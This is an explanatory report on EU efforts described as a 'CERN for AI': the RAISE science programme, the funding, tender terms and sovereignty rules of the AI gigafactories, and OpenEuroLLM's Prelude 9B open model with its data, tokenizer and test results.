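# The European Union and "CERN for AI": InvestAI, AI gigafactories and OpenEuroLLM

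## How "CERN for AI" entered European Commission policy

"CERN for AI" is a name for proposals to pool European public resources for artificial intelligence, much as governments have pooled them for particle physics at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva that twelve countries founded by treaty in 1954. People who use the name disagree about what it requires. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has applied it both to a research council, which she proposed in July 2024, and to a set of very large computing centres called AI gigafactories, which she announced in February 2025. The European Union (EU) also helps to pay for OpenEuroLLM, a separate and much smaller project that trains openly published language models. All of this draws on public money, which raises the question of what the public may expect in return, particularly whether those who benefit must publish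 the resulting models.

The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws and spending programmes and carries them out, but it does not set its own budget. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, adopt most laws together and agree the yearly budget. In a few areas the Council decides alone after consulting Parliament. One of these is the rules for EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers. National governments also choose how much of their own money to add to the EU's. An organisation like CERN is outside the EU system. States create it by signing and ratifying a convention, so a Commission president can only argue for one.

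The needs of a "CERN for AI" depend on how developers build large AI models. A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train a language model, developers have it predict the next fragment of a text, compare the prediction with the real text, adjust the weights slightly to improve it, and repeat this across an enormous collection of writing. This takes thousands of accelerators, chips such as GPUs that suit this kind of arithmetic, running together for weeks or months. Chips are only part of what developers need. In an October 2023 article, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, board members of a confederation of European AI laboratories, attributed the American lead to large teams of experts, vast computing resources and tremendous amounts of data.

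Developers decide how much of a model to release. With closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the company keeps the weights and users get access through an app or a paid API. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, but the developer may not disclose the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and documentation, under terms that allow reuse, so outsiders can check how the developers built it and try to reproduce it.

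### From a research council to computing centres

The campaign for a CERN for AI began before the Commission took an interest in the idea. Anna-Lena Rüland's *How to lobby for large international science projects* traces it to 2017 and the founders of the confederation to which Hoos and Irgens belong, now called CAIRNE. They wanted a publicly funded central hub with a network of research clusters around it and close links to industry. They wrote opinion pieces, organised events and won over several members of the European Parliament during the deliberations on the AI Act, the EU's AI safety law. ELLIS, a rival group of AI researchers, was asking for a network of institutes modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and did not want to help a competitor for the same limited funds.

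Von der Leyen took up the comparison on 18 July 2024 in *Europe’s Choice* (2024), the political guidelines on which she sought a second term. She promised start-ups and industry access to supercomputers within 100 days through an "AI Factories" initiative. On the same page, she separately promised to propose a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". She compared only the council to CERN, and her one sentence on it specified no site, budget, membership or legal form. This left room for hopeful readings. On its podcast page *A “watershed” moment*, the think tank Friends of Europe presented the council as the CERN for AI and summarised the view of its guest, the policy scholar Aaron Maniam, that a structure combining the private and public sectors was the winning formula.

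By February 2025, von der Leyen was applying the CERN comparison to AI gigafactories. She spoke at least twice at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which brought together world leaders and technology companies. The shorter speech, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*, was to European leaders and company heads. It probably dates from 10 February, since she told them that they would discuss the financing "tomorrow". She announced "AI Giga-factories" for training very large models and promised that computing power would be "a service accessible to all" rather than a monopoly of a few. She reminded her listeners that she had already proposed a "CERN of AI", and said she had picked the name because cooperation at CERN had worked. She acknowledged that AI differed from CERN in needing more capital and in needing the private sector "to be fully involved in our gigafactories".

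On 11 February 2025, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen said that the EU wanted "to replicate the success story of the CERN laboratory in Geneva". CERN hosts the world's largest particle accelerator and lets the best minds work together around it, she said, and the AI gigafactories would do the same with computing power. Researchers, entrepreneurs and investors could collaborate there, and industries could combine their data. The Commission launched InvestAI, its plan to mobilise €200 billion of AI investment, the same day. In its press release, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), von der Leyen called the venture a "unique public-private partnership, akin to a CERN for AI". Each gigafactory would hold around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as the AI factories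 then under construction.

By the time of the Paris announcement, the comparison with CERN applied to equipment rather than a research body. The guidelines had made companies a separate promise, the AI factories, but in Paris they became partners in the project compared to CERN. The openness on offer concerned access to that project. Von der Leyen praised open source as a strength of European AI, and the Commission wrote of "open, collaborative development", but neither text included a requirement that users publish what they train.

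The purpose of the gigafactories has also shifted a little since February 2025, when they were to let European scientists and companies develop "the most advanced very large models". On 16 September 2026, in her annual State of the Union address, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe need not develop frontier technology (the most capable models of the day) to get the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025. The change may be smaller than it looks, because she had already said in Paris that adoption in industry should be Europe's focus.

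### What became of the research council

Near the end of its InvestAI press release at the Paris summit, the European Commission still promised to set up an AI Research Council so that Europe could pool resources, but this time it did not mention CERN. Two months later, on 10 April 2025, the Commission wrote in *Researchers and innovators invited to shape Europe’s AI Strategy in Science* (2025) that the council "will take the form of a Resource for AI Science in Europe", or RAISE.

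In June 2025, CERN answered the Commission's consultation together with the molecular biology laboratory EMBL, the astronomy organisation ESO and the neutron research centre ILL. In *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025), they asked for a council with the authority to set strategic directions and oversee their implementation. Below it would be a limited number of centres of excellence, some of them inside existing laboratories. They described this as a federated model, so CERN was not asking for a second CERN on a single site.

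The Commission chose a looser structure. Its *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science*, published in October 2025, describes RAISE as a "virtual institute" with two aims: research that improves AI, and the use of AI in other sciences. Its core consists of networks of leading researchers, each covering one discipline such as materials science, and a network of laboratories working on frontier AI. The Commission argued for pooling resources because the EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, while the United States has 75% and China has 15%.

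Officials launched a pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. A further €600 million from the same programme would pay for researchers to use the gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025).

Accounts differ on whether RAISE is also a "CERN for AI". *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception* (Science|Business, 2025) described it as the Commission's way of keeping the July 2024 promise. The AI Research Council became RAISE, which supports that description. But none of the officials quoted in the article used the phrase "CERN for AI", and the Commission's launch press release does not mention CERN. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, told the conference that RAISE would create no new physical institute and was about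 "connecting the dots" between existing scientists.

The audience in Copenhagen was divided. Kurt Deketelaere, who heads the League of European Research Universities, found the strategy "quite visionary" but wanted timely, sustained funding. The investor Nathan Benaich had attended three sessions on RAISE and still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms". Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called it "a process rather than a structure", which seems fair, since RAISE consists of a secretariat and a series of grant calls. Much of the money might not reach projects until 2028 or 2029.

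RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, and the Commission was recruiting scientists to advise it, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). In October the Commission added a scheme under which companies and foundations pledge models, computing capacity, data or training to researchers. Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to sign up, The Brussels Times reported in *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

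CERN itself made one of the announcements under that scheme. On 15 October 2026, it signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French company that builds open-weight models, to develop a model for collider physics trained on billions of simulated proton collisions. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, spoke of capabilities that could "be shared" and that the whole physics community could use. A statement of intent is an early step, and the announcement contains no terms for publishing the model.

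### CAIRNE's six attributes

Hoos and Irgens, who had campaigned for a "CERN for AI", sharply criticised the Commission's use of the phrase in a viewpoint for the news service Science|Business. By then chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, they accused the Commission of "playing with words" and wrote that nothing it had set up resembled a CERN for AI. The article, from the winter of 2025–26, draws on a CAIRNE report of December 2025. The university association CESAER presented the article on 6 February 2026 in its *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). Hoos and Irgens credit CERN's success to six attributes, which are specific enough to test whether a project resembles CERN.

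CERN is an intergovernmental organisation established by treaty. Chatham House, the British policy institute, has argued that this status, with its immunities and direct government contributions, insulates the laboratory from political pressure. The gigafactories have a weaker legal basis. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* explains that the EU's contribution to them rests on Council Regulation 2026/150, which amended the EuroHPC rules in January 2026. The Council can amend those rules again. RAISE has a still weaker basis, since it rests on a Commission strategy and the grant calls that follow from it.

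The next attribute is independence, which for Hoos and Irgens means independence from industry, from any one country and from any one organisation, including the Commission. They add that CERN takes only public funding. By design, the gigafactories do not meet this criterion, since von der Leyen wanted industry fully involved. RAISE comes closer because its core money is public, but the Commission launched it and controls the grants, and companies are to have a place in its governance. CAIRNE's own plan, as Rüland describes it, also includes close links to industry, so the objection must be to private control and private capital, not to contact with companies.

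CERN's governing body has two delegates from each member country, one scientific and one political. EuroHPC gives participating states a say in the gigafactory programme, but its role is to supply computing capacity, and industry is to lead the sites. In its strategy for RAISE, the European Commission promised representation for member states, both scientific communities and the private sector, with a high-level academic board that "can provide scientific guidance". This includes the right people but gives scientists an advisory role, whereas at CERN they help make decisions.

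Hoos and Irgens ask for funding that is substantial, stable and long-term. Much of the gigafactories' funding is hoped for rather than committed. When the tender opened in July 2026, Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, put the committed sum at about €1 billion. The RAISE pilot is small, and its expansion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034. Seven years is a long period by EU standards, but CERN's treaty has supported projects that ran for decades.

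The Commission's plans have moved furthest from CERN on physical concentration. In February 2025 it spoke of four gigafactories, and by 30 July 2026 it was inviting bids for seven, as Euronews reported in *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). RAISE has no site at all. But physical concentration is also the weakest test of the six attributes. According to Rüland, critics of the proposal, including ELLIS members, argued that the CERN label made no sense for AI, because AI research, unlike collider physics, does not need its computing power in one central place. This is a fair point about people, who can use a distant machine from their own desks, but it is weaker for the largest training runs, in which thousands of chips must exchange results constantly and work best side by side. A gigafactory would concentrate the chips, but having seven sites might well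 disperse the critical mass of talent that Hoos and Irgens have in mind.

The last attribute is the circulation of scientists, who spend time at CERN and take what they learn back to their home institutions. RAISE comes closest to CERN here. The pilot includes €75 million for networks of excellence and doctoral networks, and the strategy adds fellowships and mobility schemes, but researchers will move between existing laboratories rather than to and from a shared one. On this attribute, von der Leyen promised only that the gigafactories would be "open for the best talents".

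By CAIRNE's criteria, neither venture is a CERN, and the gigafactories are further from it than the science programme. But CAIRNE chose those criteria, and it has wanted a central institute since its foundation. Hoos and Irgens show that CERN has these six attributes and that it succeeded, but not that all six are necessary, or that an arrangement for physics would suit a field in which private companies build most of the leading systems. The charge of wordplay fits the press release better than von der Leyen's speech to the working meeting, to which it is a little unfair because she named the main difference herself.

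### The case for the comparison

The Commission's best reply is already in the Paris speeches. Governments built the Large Hadron Collider for physicists to share because no physics department could afford its own, and a start-up or a university hospital cannot afford 100,000 AI accelerators either. If the comparison is about shared access to equipment that is too expensive for any one user, it does not depend on a treaty or a two-delegate council. Von der Leyen wanted developers to compete on how innovative they are, "not just on their access to chips". CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL gave this reading some support when they jointly called AI factories and gigafactories "an excellent model to cluster resources". As a condition, they wanted access for scientific research built in from the outset, with dedicated funding or a reserved share of capacity.

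Early reactions were more positive than CAIRNE's. Sophie Hogan (2025) collected several in *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, published by Research Professional News nine days after the announcement. Nebojša Nakićenović, deputy chair of the Commission's group of chief scientific advisers, called the plan "a great initiative" and consistent with the group's advice to create a *distributed* institute for AI. Ljubiša Bojić, lead author of a 2024 paper on a CERN for AI, considered the plan a substantial step but wanted it to include ethics, testing and research from several disciplines. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank with its own proposal for such an institution, called the funding "very promising" and asked where the sites would be and who would run them. These reactions came months before there were any rules for the tender.

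Others in Hogan's article doubted that hardware was the right thing to copy from CERN. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's CSC computing centre, suggested making better use of EuroHPC before building something similar. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that CERN's founders had wanted international collaboration in fundamental science, not just "pooling resources to build bigger and bigger facilities". Matteo Cinelli, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, worried about access, which is the basis of the Commission's own comparison with CERN. He said the gigafactories would be "just expensive, inefficient projects" if they became slow, centralised institutions that few people could use.

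## How the AI gigafactories are to be funded, built and used

The €200 billion that the Commission attached to InvestAI in February 2025 combined private pledges with a promised EU contribution. Companies and investors in an industry campaign, the EU AI Champions Initiative, had pledged €150 billion, and von der Leyen announced that the EU would add €50 billion. The total included a €20 billion fund for the gigafactories. For its initial share, the Commission named only existing programmes, such as Horizon Europe, Digital Europe and InvestEU, and it invited member states to add regional development money that the EU had already allotted to them. On this evidence, none of the €200 billion was clearly new public money.

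The fund that von der Leyen announced was most likely never created. As the Commission described it, EU money would take on more of the risk so that other investors could take on less. Draft slides from EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking that runs the gigafactory tender, list terms of reference for an "InvestAI facility" among the documents planned for the call, so officials still had some such vehicle in mind during the preparations. The Commission also signed a memorandum with the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm. The bank would advise bidders and might co-finance their projects, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. But none of the annexes to the final tender concerns an InvestAI facility, and the public money will reach the gigafactories through purchase contracts. The €20 billion now refers to the private investment that the Commission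 hopes to attract.

### From four sites to seven

In April 2025 the Commission included the gigafactories in its AI Continent Action Plan, which covers computing, data, skills, the use of AI in industry and simpler rules. The infrastructure part builds on the AI factories, which add free support for start-ups and smaller companies to the EU's supercomputers. By June 2026, EuroHPC JU counted 19 AI factories in 16 countries, plus 13 "antennas" that give other places remote access, for an investment of €2.6 billion. The Commission also wanted up to five gigafactories, one more than von der Leyen had announced in Paris.

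It then invited expressions of interest in building one. By 20 June 2025 it had received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 member states, which was far more than it expected, as it announced in *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). The expressions of interest were non-binding, but they led the EU to raise the number of sites it would fund to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

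In January 2026, Regulation 2026/150 allowed two forms of public support. Answering questions before the tender, EuroHPC JU explained that the EU and the states could either pay upfront towards the chips, networking and cooling, or promise to buy computing time and pay for it over about five years. Both options would be worth the same after adjusting for the cost of capital. States had to commit their money before the call opened but would have no say in which consortium won, so that no government could steer its subsidy to a favoured company.

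EuroHPC opened the call on 30 July 2026, after hoping to do so in February. By then it had dropped the construction subsidy and would only buy computing time. Eighteen member states, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, had signed up to buy jointly with the EU, according to the Commission's launch text on the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

### What bidders must build

The call has two lots, one for medium gigafactories and one for large ones, and each project grows in two phases. The table gives the terms from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026).

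| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum accelerators, Phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum accelerators, Phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing, Phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per project, Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, Phase 2 (if the next budget allows) | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

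These accelerator counts are measured in multiples of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. EuroHPC expects bidders to install newer chips. If a newer chip had two and a half times the computing power of an H100, 40,000 of them would meet the 100,000 minimum. The February 2025 plan was for 100,000 of the latest chips, which would have made a considerably larger machine.

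In Phase 1, a medium gigafactory would be only about as big as Europe's most powerful existing AI factory, which runs on the German supercomputer JUPITER. EuroHPC uses JUPITER as its yardstick and estimates its capacity at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. The gigafactory would reach three times that size only in Phase 2. Bidders must include a binding roadmap for this expansion, although EU funding for it is not yet certain.

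Consortia of companies, public bodies and investors may bid, either as a group or through a company they set up for the purpose. Each must appoint a coordinator controlled by EU entities or citizens, and a hosting entity established in a member state. Other members can come from outside the EU, including from any OECD country, so an American company may join. EuroHPC allows this because the EU market may not be able to supply everything a gigafactory needs.

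A project can also spread over several countries. One site must then have at least 75,000 accelerators, and the consortium can count smaller sites elsewhere towards the Lot 2 total. Nokia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, the telecoms operator Telia and the energy-storage firm Skeleton plan to use this option to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, as Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. In mid-November they had not yet chosen the Swedish location.

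Independent experts evaluate the bids, and EuroHPC's governing board then ranks them and offers contracts in that order until the money runs out. A winner signs a framework contract for six and a half years together with a first purchase contract. It has at most 18 months to get the Phase 1 machine running and through a technical audit. If Phase 2 is funded, it has a further 12 months to expand.

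### Buying computing time in advance

Public buyers pay only after an audit confirms that the machine works. They then pay in instalments over five years in exchange for a guaranteed amount of computing time. The consortium has to finance construction itself, but it can show lenders a contract with a customer that is unlikely to go bankrupt. EuroHPC calls the public sector a "strategic anchor customer", meaning a buyer whose advance commitment makes it easier to raise the rest of the money.

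EuroHPC estimates that one gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, so seven would cost at least €28–35 billion. The Commission expects €30 billion in total, with up to €10 billion from public budgets, half from the EU and half from the states, and at least €20 billion from private investors. Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* rightly calls the total "a mobilisation estimate, not funding already secured".

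Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is firm. It comes from the 2021–2027 budget, with €400 million for the four medium projects and €600 million for the three large ones. The remaining €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which the member states and Parliament have yet to agree, and on a successor to EuroHPC being created. Member states must at least match the EU's contribution in each phase. If they match the €1 billion in Phase 1, the public commitment would be €2 billion, or about 7% of the headline figure.

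The EU's purchases also may not exceed 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. If the equipment costs €3 billion, the EU can commit at most €510 million. That is above the €500 million ceiling for a medium project, so the example fits only Lot 2, where the EU can spend up to €1 billion on each project. If the states match the EU exactly, public buyers commit €1.02 billion, or 34% of the equipment cost. Other customers must cover the remaining €1.98 billion, as well as the building, electricity and staff.

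The 17% cap applies to each phase separately. If a consortium spends €1 billion on equipment in Phase 1 and €2 billion in Phase 2, the EU's firm commitment is €170 million, and the other €340 million depends on the next budget.

The public's share of a gigafactory's computing time depends on the hourly price that bidders quote for each type of chip, not on the 34% of the equipment cost that the public pays. To stay in business, an operator will have to include the building and power in that price. The public contribution of €1.02 billion is about a fifth to a quarter of the €4–5 billion that EuroHPC estimates for a whole gigafactory, and the public's share of the time may end up closer to that. However, EuroHPC scores bids on price and expects the discounts that large long-term customers usually get.

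### What public users would get

EuroHPC divides the services it wants to buy into three layers. The lowest is managed access to the hardware, for expert teams that bring their own software. Above it is a development platform with the usual tools already installed, which should suit scientists and AI developers. The top layer is ready-made services, such as hosted models (open-source or commercial), translation or document analysis, for public administrations and small companies without AI specialists. In large gigafactories, 60% of the first public purchase goes to the two lower layers and 40% to ready-made services. In medium ones, the split is even.

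The states decide how to use the computing time they buy, and states without a gigafactory may also buy time. This arrangement falls somewhat short of the guaranteed access for research that CERN and its partner laboratories had requested. Scientists are among the intended users of the public share, but they would split it with ministries and small businesses.

Training a very large model on public computing time may be difficult, because public users share the schedule with commercial customers. EuroHPC requires the operator to offer a single undivided block of capacity for such runs, but only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible". A university that wanted to train such a model would depend on the operator's goodwill or on how much capacity commercial customers were using at the time.

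### Sovereignty rules and the hyperscaler exception

Sovereignty is a main purpose of the programme, and EuroHPC sets conditions to protect it. Operators must store and process data from a gigafactory's core operations inside the EU, under the law of a member state. Staff of the coordinator or the hosting entity must do critical work, such as system administration and disaster recovery, on EU territory. By its fourth year of operation, the gigafactory should run on a cloud and AI software stack that Europeans control, with open-source components where possible. A public governance body must authorise any substantial change of ownership.

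The conditions are weakest for hardware, where EuroHPC only encourages bidders to consider European chips by Phase 2. The accelerators will mostly be American for now, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that consortia can get them, as the European documentation centre CDE Almería notes. The Commission presented the letters as a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the United States.

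The dispute, however, is mostly about customers. EuroHPC allows "global service providers and international industrial partners (e.g. hyperscalers)" to become anchor customers alongside the public sector. Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google. They could rent part of a gigafactory, run it themselves and sell services from it to their own users. Those services would not have to meet the general sovereignty conditions.

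The think tank Open Future objects in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory profitable will probably include those whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. European data centre operators already often lease new capacity to the three big American companies, because such contracts recoup the investment faster. Open Future also questions building ahead of demand, arguing that the EU is assuming European companies, researchers and public bodies will come to need computing of this kind and scale, and is pushing European AI in that direction.

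EuroHPC reasons that a gigafactory that opens half empty could fail before European demand grows to fill it, and that specialised cloud companies can make it viable in the meantime, particularly in Phase 1. A bidder that relies on a few large customers must explain how it will manage the risk and present a "clear, proportionate and time-bound strategy" for bringing in more of the European AI sector. User screening covers the whole facility, including any capacity that a hyperscaler rents, and the public governance body must approve access agreements with non-EU entities that raise security or autonomy concerns.

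Those limits meet part of Open Future's objection. They let public authorities monitor who uses the machine and can keep out users who pose a threat, but they do little about dependence. Bidders propose their own timetable for diversifying, and EuroHPC assesses it when scoring the bids, not as a condition of eligibility. An operator that has borrowed several billion euros on the basis of one Microsoft contract will find it hard to let that contract lapse in year five. But Open Future does not show that European customers could fill a gigafactory from the first day, and a sovereign data centre would not help if nobody used it.

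European AI companies had raised a related worry months before the call. In a letter of 2 March 2026, on the letterhead of its German member KI Bundesverband (2026), the European AI Forum urged EuroHPC to check whether non-European hyperscalers in a consortium would create structural dependencies, and to reject any consortium that such a company dominated or controlled. It also asked for priority access for Europeans and for flexible national funding. The rule that EU owners must control the coordinator partly addresses the worry about hyperscalers, since it keeps a non-European one from leading a consortium. But the letter's concern was with hyperscalers that join a consortium, and a hyperscaler can become very important to a gigafactory without joining.

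### Moving deadlines

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December. It did so after receiving no bids, according to the Spanish business site Economía Digital (*Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). On 5 November EuroHPC gave the two lots separate deadlines, extending Lot 1 to 4 February 2027 and leaving Lot 2 at 3 December (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, EuroHPC JU, 2026). On 30 November the news agency Europa Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that Lot 2 had been extended again, to 30 December (*Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, El Derecho, 2026). If that report is right, both lots are still open.

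EuroHPC says Lot 1 was extended because member states need time to finish their national budgets and commit their money. This is compatible with the report that no bids had arrived. The lack of bids three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since consortia of this size tend to submit late and can hardly complete their financial plans before they know what their governments will pay. Europa Press reported that Lot 2 was extended because the bidders themselves needed longer to prepare, which is a little more worrying for a programme that had 76 interested parties in 2025.

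Spain illustrates the difficulty. Its Lot 2 bid brings together the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. As of October, Spain and Portugal had pledged €200 million for Phase 1 but had not reached an agreement on the project, and Spain had secured another €50 million for Phase 2, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). The EU may spend up to €800 million on a large project in Phase 2, but only if states match it, so Spain's €50 million would bring in a sixteenth of the maximum EU funding.

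The technical requirements may also have become harder to meet. On 19 November, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels was demanding more powerful chips and pushing consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive models. The article names Germany, Italy and Greece as Spain's rivals. News reports up to early December describe groups that intend to bid, but none that has done so.

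When the call opened, the Commission aimed to have gigafactories operating by mid-2028, Euronews reported. EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027, which would have left barely enough time for the 18 months allowed for construction. That schedule is now tight for the medium gigafactories, because their bidders may apply as late as February 2027 and experts must then evaluate the bids. A consortium that signed its contract in June 2027 and took the full 18 months would open its gigafactory in December 2028.

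## OpenEuroLLM and its first model

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of 20 partners that train language models on supercomputers EuroHPC already runs. It is not part of the gigafactory programme. The consortium began work on 1 February 2025, according to the launch statement on the website of LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland.

Jan Hajič, a computational linguist at Charles University in Prague, coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory, co-leads it. The project is meant to strengthen European sovereignty, but the American chipmaker AMD has owned Silo AI since buying it for $665 million in 2024. The other partners include universities, computing centres and AI companies such as Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's LightOn.

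Kowatek's *Open source LLMs hit Europe’s digital sovereignty roadmap* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article, gives the budget for building the models as €37.4 million, with roughly €20 million from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology. Hajič's *OpenEuroLLM* (2025), a set of slides for a June 2025 meeting in Poznań, also credits the Czech education ministry and the national agencies of other partners. It puts OpenEuroLLM, the sister project LLMs4EU and the body that coordinates them at about €80 million in total, excluding computing time.

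OpenEuroLLM is easily confused with EuroLLM, another EU-funded project, whose members include the University of Edinburgh and the translation company Unbabel. EuroLLM is older and had released three sizes of model by February 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty* lists OpenEuroLLM as a separate initiative with similar aims. The two teams cooperate informally, mainly on data.

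### From a data catalogue to a training run

The consortium started with a catalogue of existing training data, due in July 2025. OpenEuroLLM's *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets* explains that the partners collected the available datasets for each target language and measured their size, text lengths and noise. They then put shared copies on several EuroHPC machines so that each research group wouldn't have to download and store many terabytes of the same data.

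To find out which dataset produces the best model, developers can train the same small model on each one and compare the results. Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) did this with eight well-known datasets in *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*. They trained models with 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion, 300 billion or 1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. By repeating the comparison at several model sizes, researchers can see whether one dataset's lead holds as models grow, before they spend months of supercomputer time on a larger one. The team also published the intermediate checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training.

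In later experiments, the consortium worked with HPLT, a European project that collects web text, to train 2-billion-parameter models for individual languages. The consortium then trained another series of models of the same size, on 4 trillion tokens each, to work out how much text in each language a multilingual model's training data should include.

Two new datasets also came out of the first year. MixtureVitae, which the consortium built with the open-source AI group LAION and others, consists of text under permissive terms. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) calls it the first such dataset to match or beat strong collections with less clear rights, such as FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. The other, MultiSynt, addresses the shortage of text in smaller languages. Researchers machine-translated good English text into languages such as Swedish, Icelandic and Hungarian, according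 to AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026). Translation adds text in these languages, but it still covers only the subjects English speakers chose to write about.

By June 2025 the project had 3 million GPU hours on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna, and 1.5 million on LUMI. A GPU hour is one chip working for one hour. In December 2025 EuroHPC granted the project more than 10 million GPU hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. OpenEuroLLM (2025) said it was the first AI project to get such strategic access across several centres.

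The first models were due on 31 July 2026, according to OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables*. In March the consortium was still planning to release a model of 8 billion parameters by the summer, but AI Sweden, one of the partners, wrote five days later that the first models would come in the autumn. The finished model, Prelude 9B, came out at the start of December, four months late. The delay matters less because the project was already publishing checkpoints in July, while the model was still training. These arguably met the deadline as written, which required only an "initial release" of weights and tokenizers.

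### What is in Prelude 9B

Prelude is a base model, so it only continues text. It has 9.095 billion parameters and closely follows the design of Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the consortium trained the weights from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 GPUs on Leonardo. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the release includes the weights, checkpoints, training code, logs, evaluation results and most of the training data, all under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use and modification.

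OpenEuroLLM's own pages differ slightly on the data. The release announcement gives 35 languages, and the project page gives 36. The lower figure may leave out English, since the project's current catalogue contains English and 35 other languages. The pages also differ on how much of the data is English. The project page puts English alone at about 80%, while the announcement and the OpenEuroLLM model card give that figure for English, mathematics and code together. The combined figure is more plausible, because the developers used about 70% English, 7% code and 5% mathematics when they sampled the same collection of texts to train a newer tokenizer.

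The remaining 20% is about 2 trillion tokens, or some 57 billion for each of the 35 other languages if divided equally. But large languages have far more text available than Maltese or Irish, and OpenEuroLLM warns that Prelude performs best in the well-resourced ones. A fifth of the data is a modest share for a project meant to serve European languages. The usual defence is that models carry over much of what they learn from English, and that most of the other languages lack enough good text to fill a larger share.

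The consortium's list of sources for Prelude includes DCLM but not MixtureVitae, although the project had contrasted DCLM's terms with MixtureVitae's nine months earlier. MixtureVitae may still be in the data for the last phase of training, which the consortium has not yet published. For now, a company that chose Prelude for its clean data rights would have to check the terms of each source.

The consortium also built its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. A tokenizer made mainly for English breaks a Finnish or Latvian word into many pieces, which makes the text slower and more expensive to process. Prelude's tokenizer has about 262,000 entries, which leaves room for more whole words and common fragments from European languages. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that the project's large tokenizer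 averaged 2.12 tokens per word on 200 Wikipedia articles in each of 38 languages, compared with 2.31 for its smaller one.

Prelude's large vocabulary requires two large tables, one for input and one for output, each with an entry for every token. Together they hold 2.15 billion parameters, or 24% of the total, which leaves 6.9 billion for the rest of the network. EuroLLM's 9-billion-parameter model has half as many entries and has 8.1 billion parameters for the rest of its network.

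Prelude's vocabulary also seems to lack Georgian script. Its size matches that of the tokenizer's first version, which had no Georgian script and had to spell out Georgian words byte by byte. In tests that OpenEuroLLM published with the second version, the first needed almost 23 tokens per Georgian word, and the second needed fewer than three. Across 36 languages, the first version averaged 2.43 tokens per word, worse than the 2.13 of Google's Gemma 3. Without Georgian, its average would have been about 1.84. The first version therefore works for most European languages, but if Prelude does use it, the model is close to unusable for Georgian, which the project set out to cover.

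### How it compares in tests

OpenEuroLLM reports that Prelude is consistently among the strongest open models it evaluated on multilingual tests of reading comprehension, general knowledge and grammar. In English, it describes Prelude only as "broadly competitive" with other fully open models of about the same size. For the English tests, the developers removed questions that also appeared in the training data, since a model can answer those from memory.

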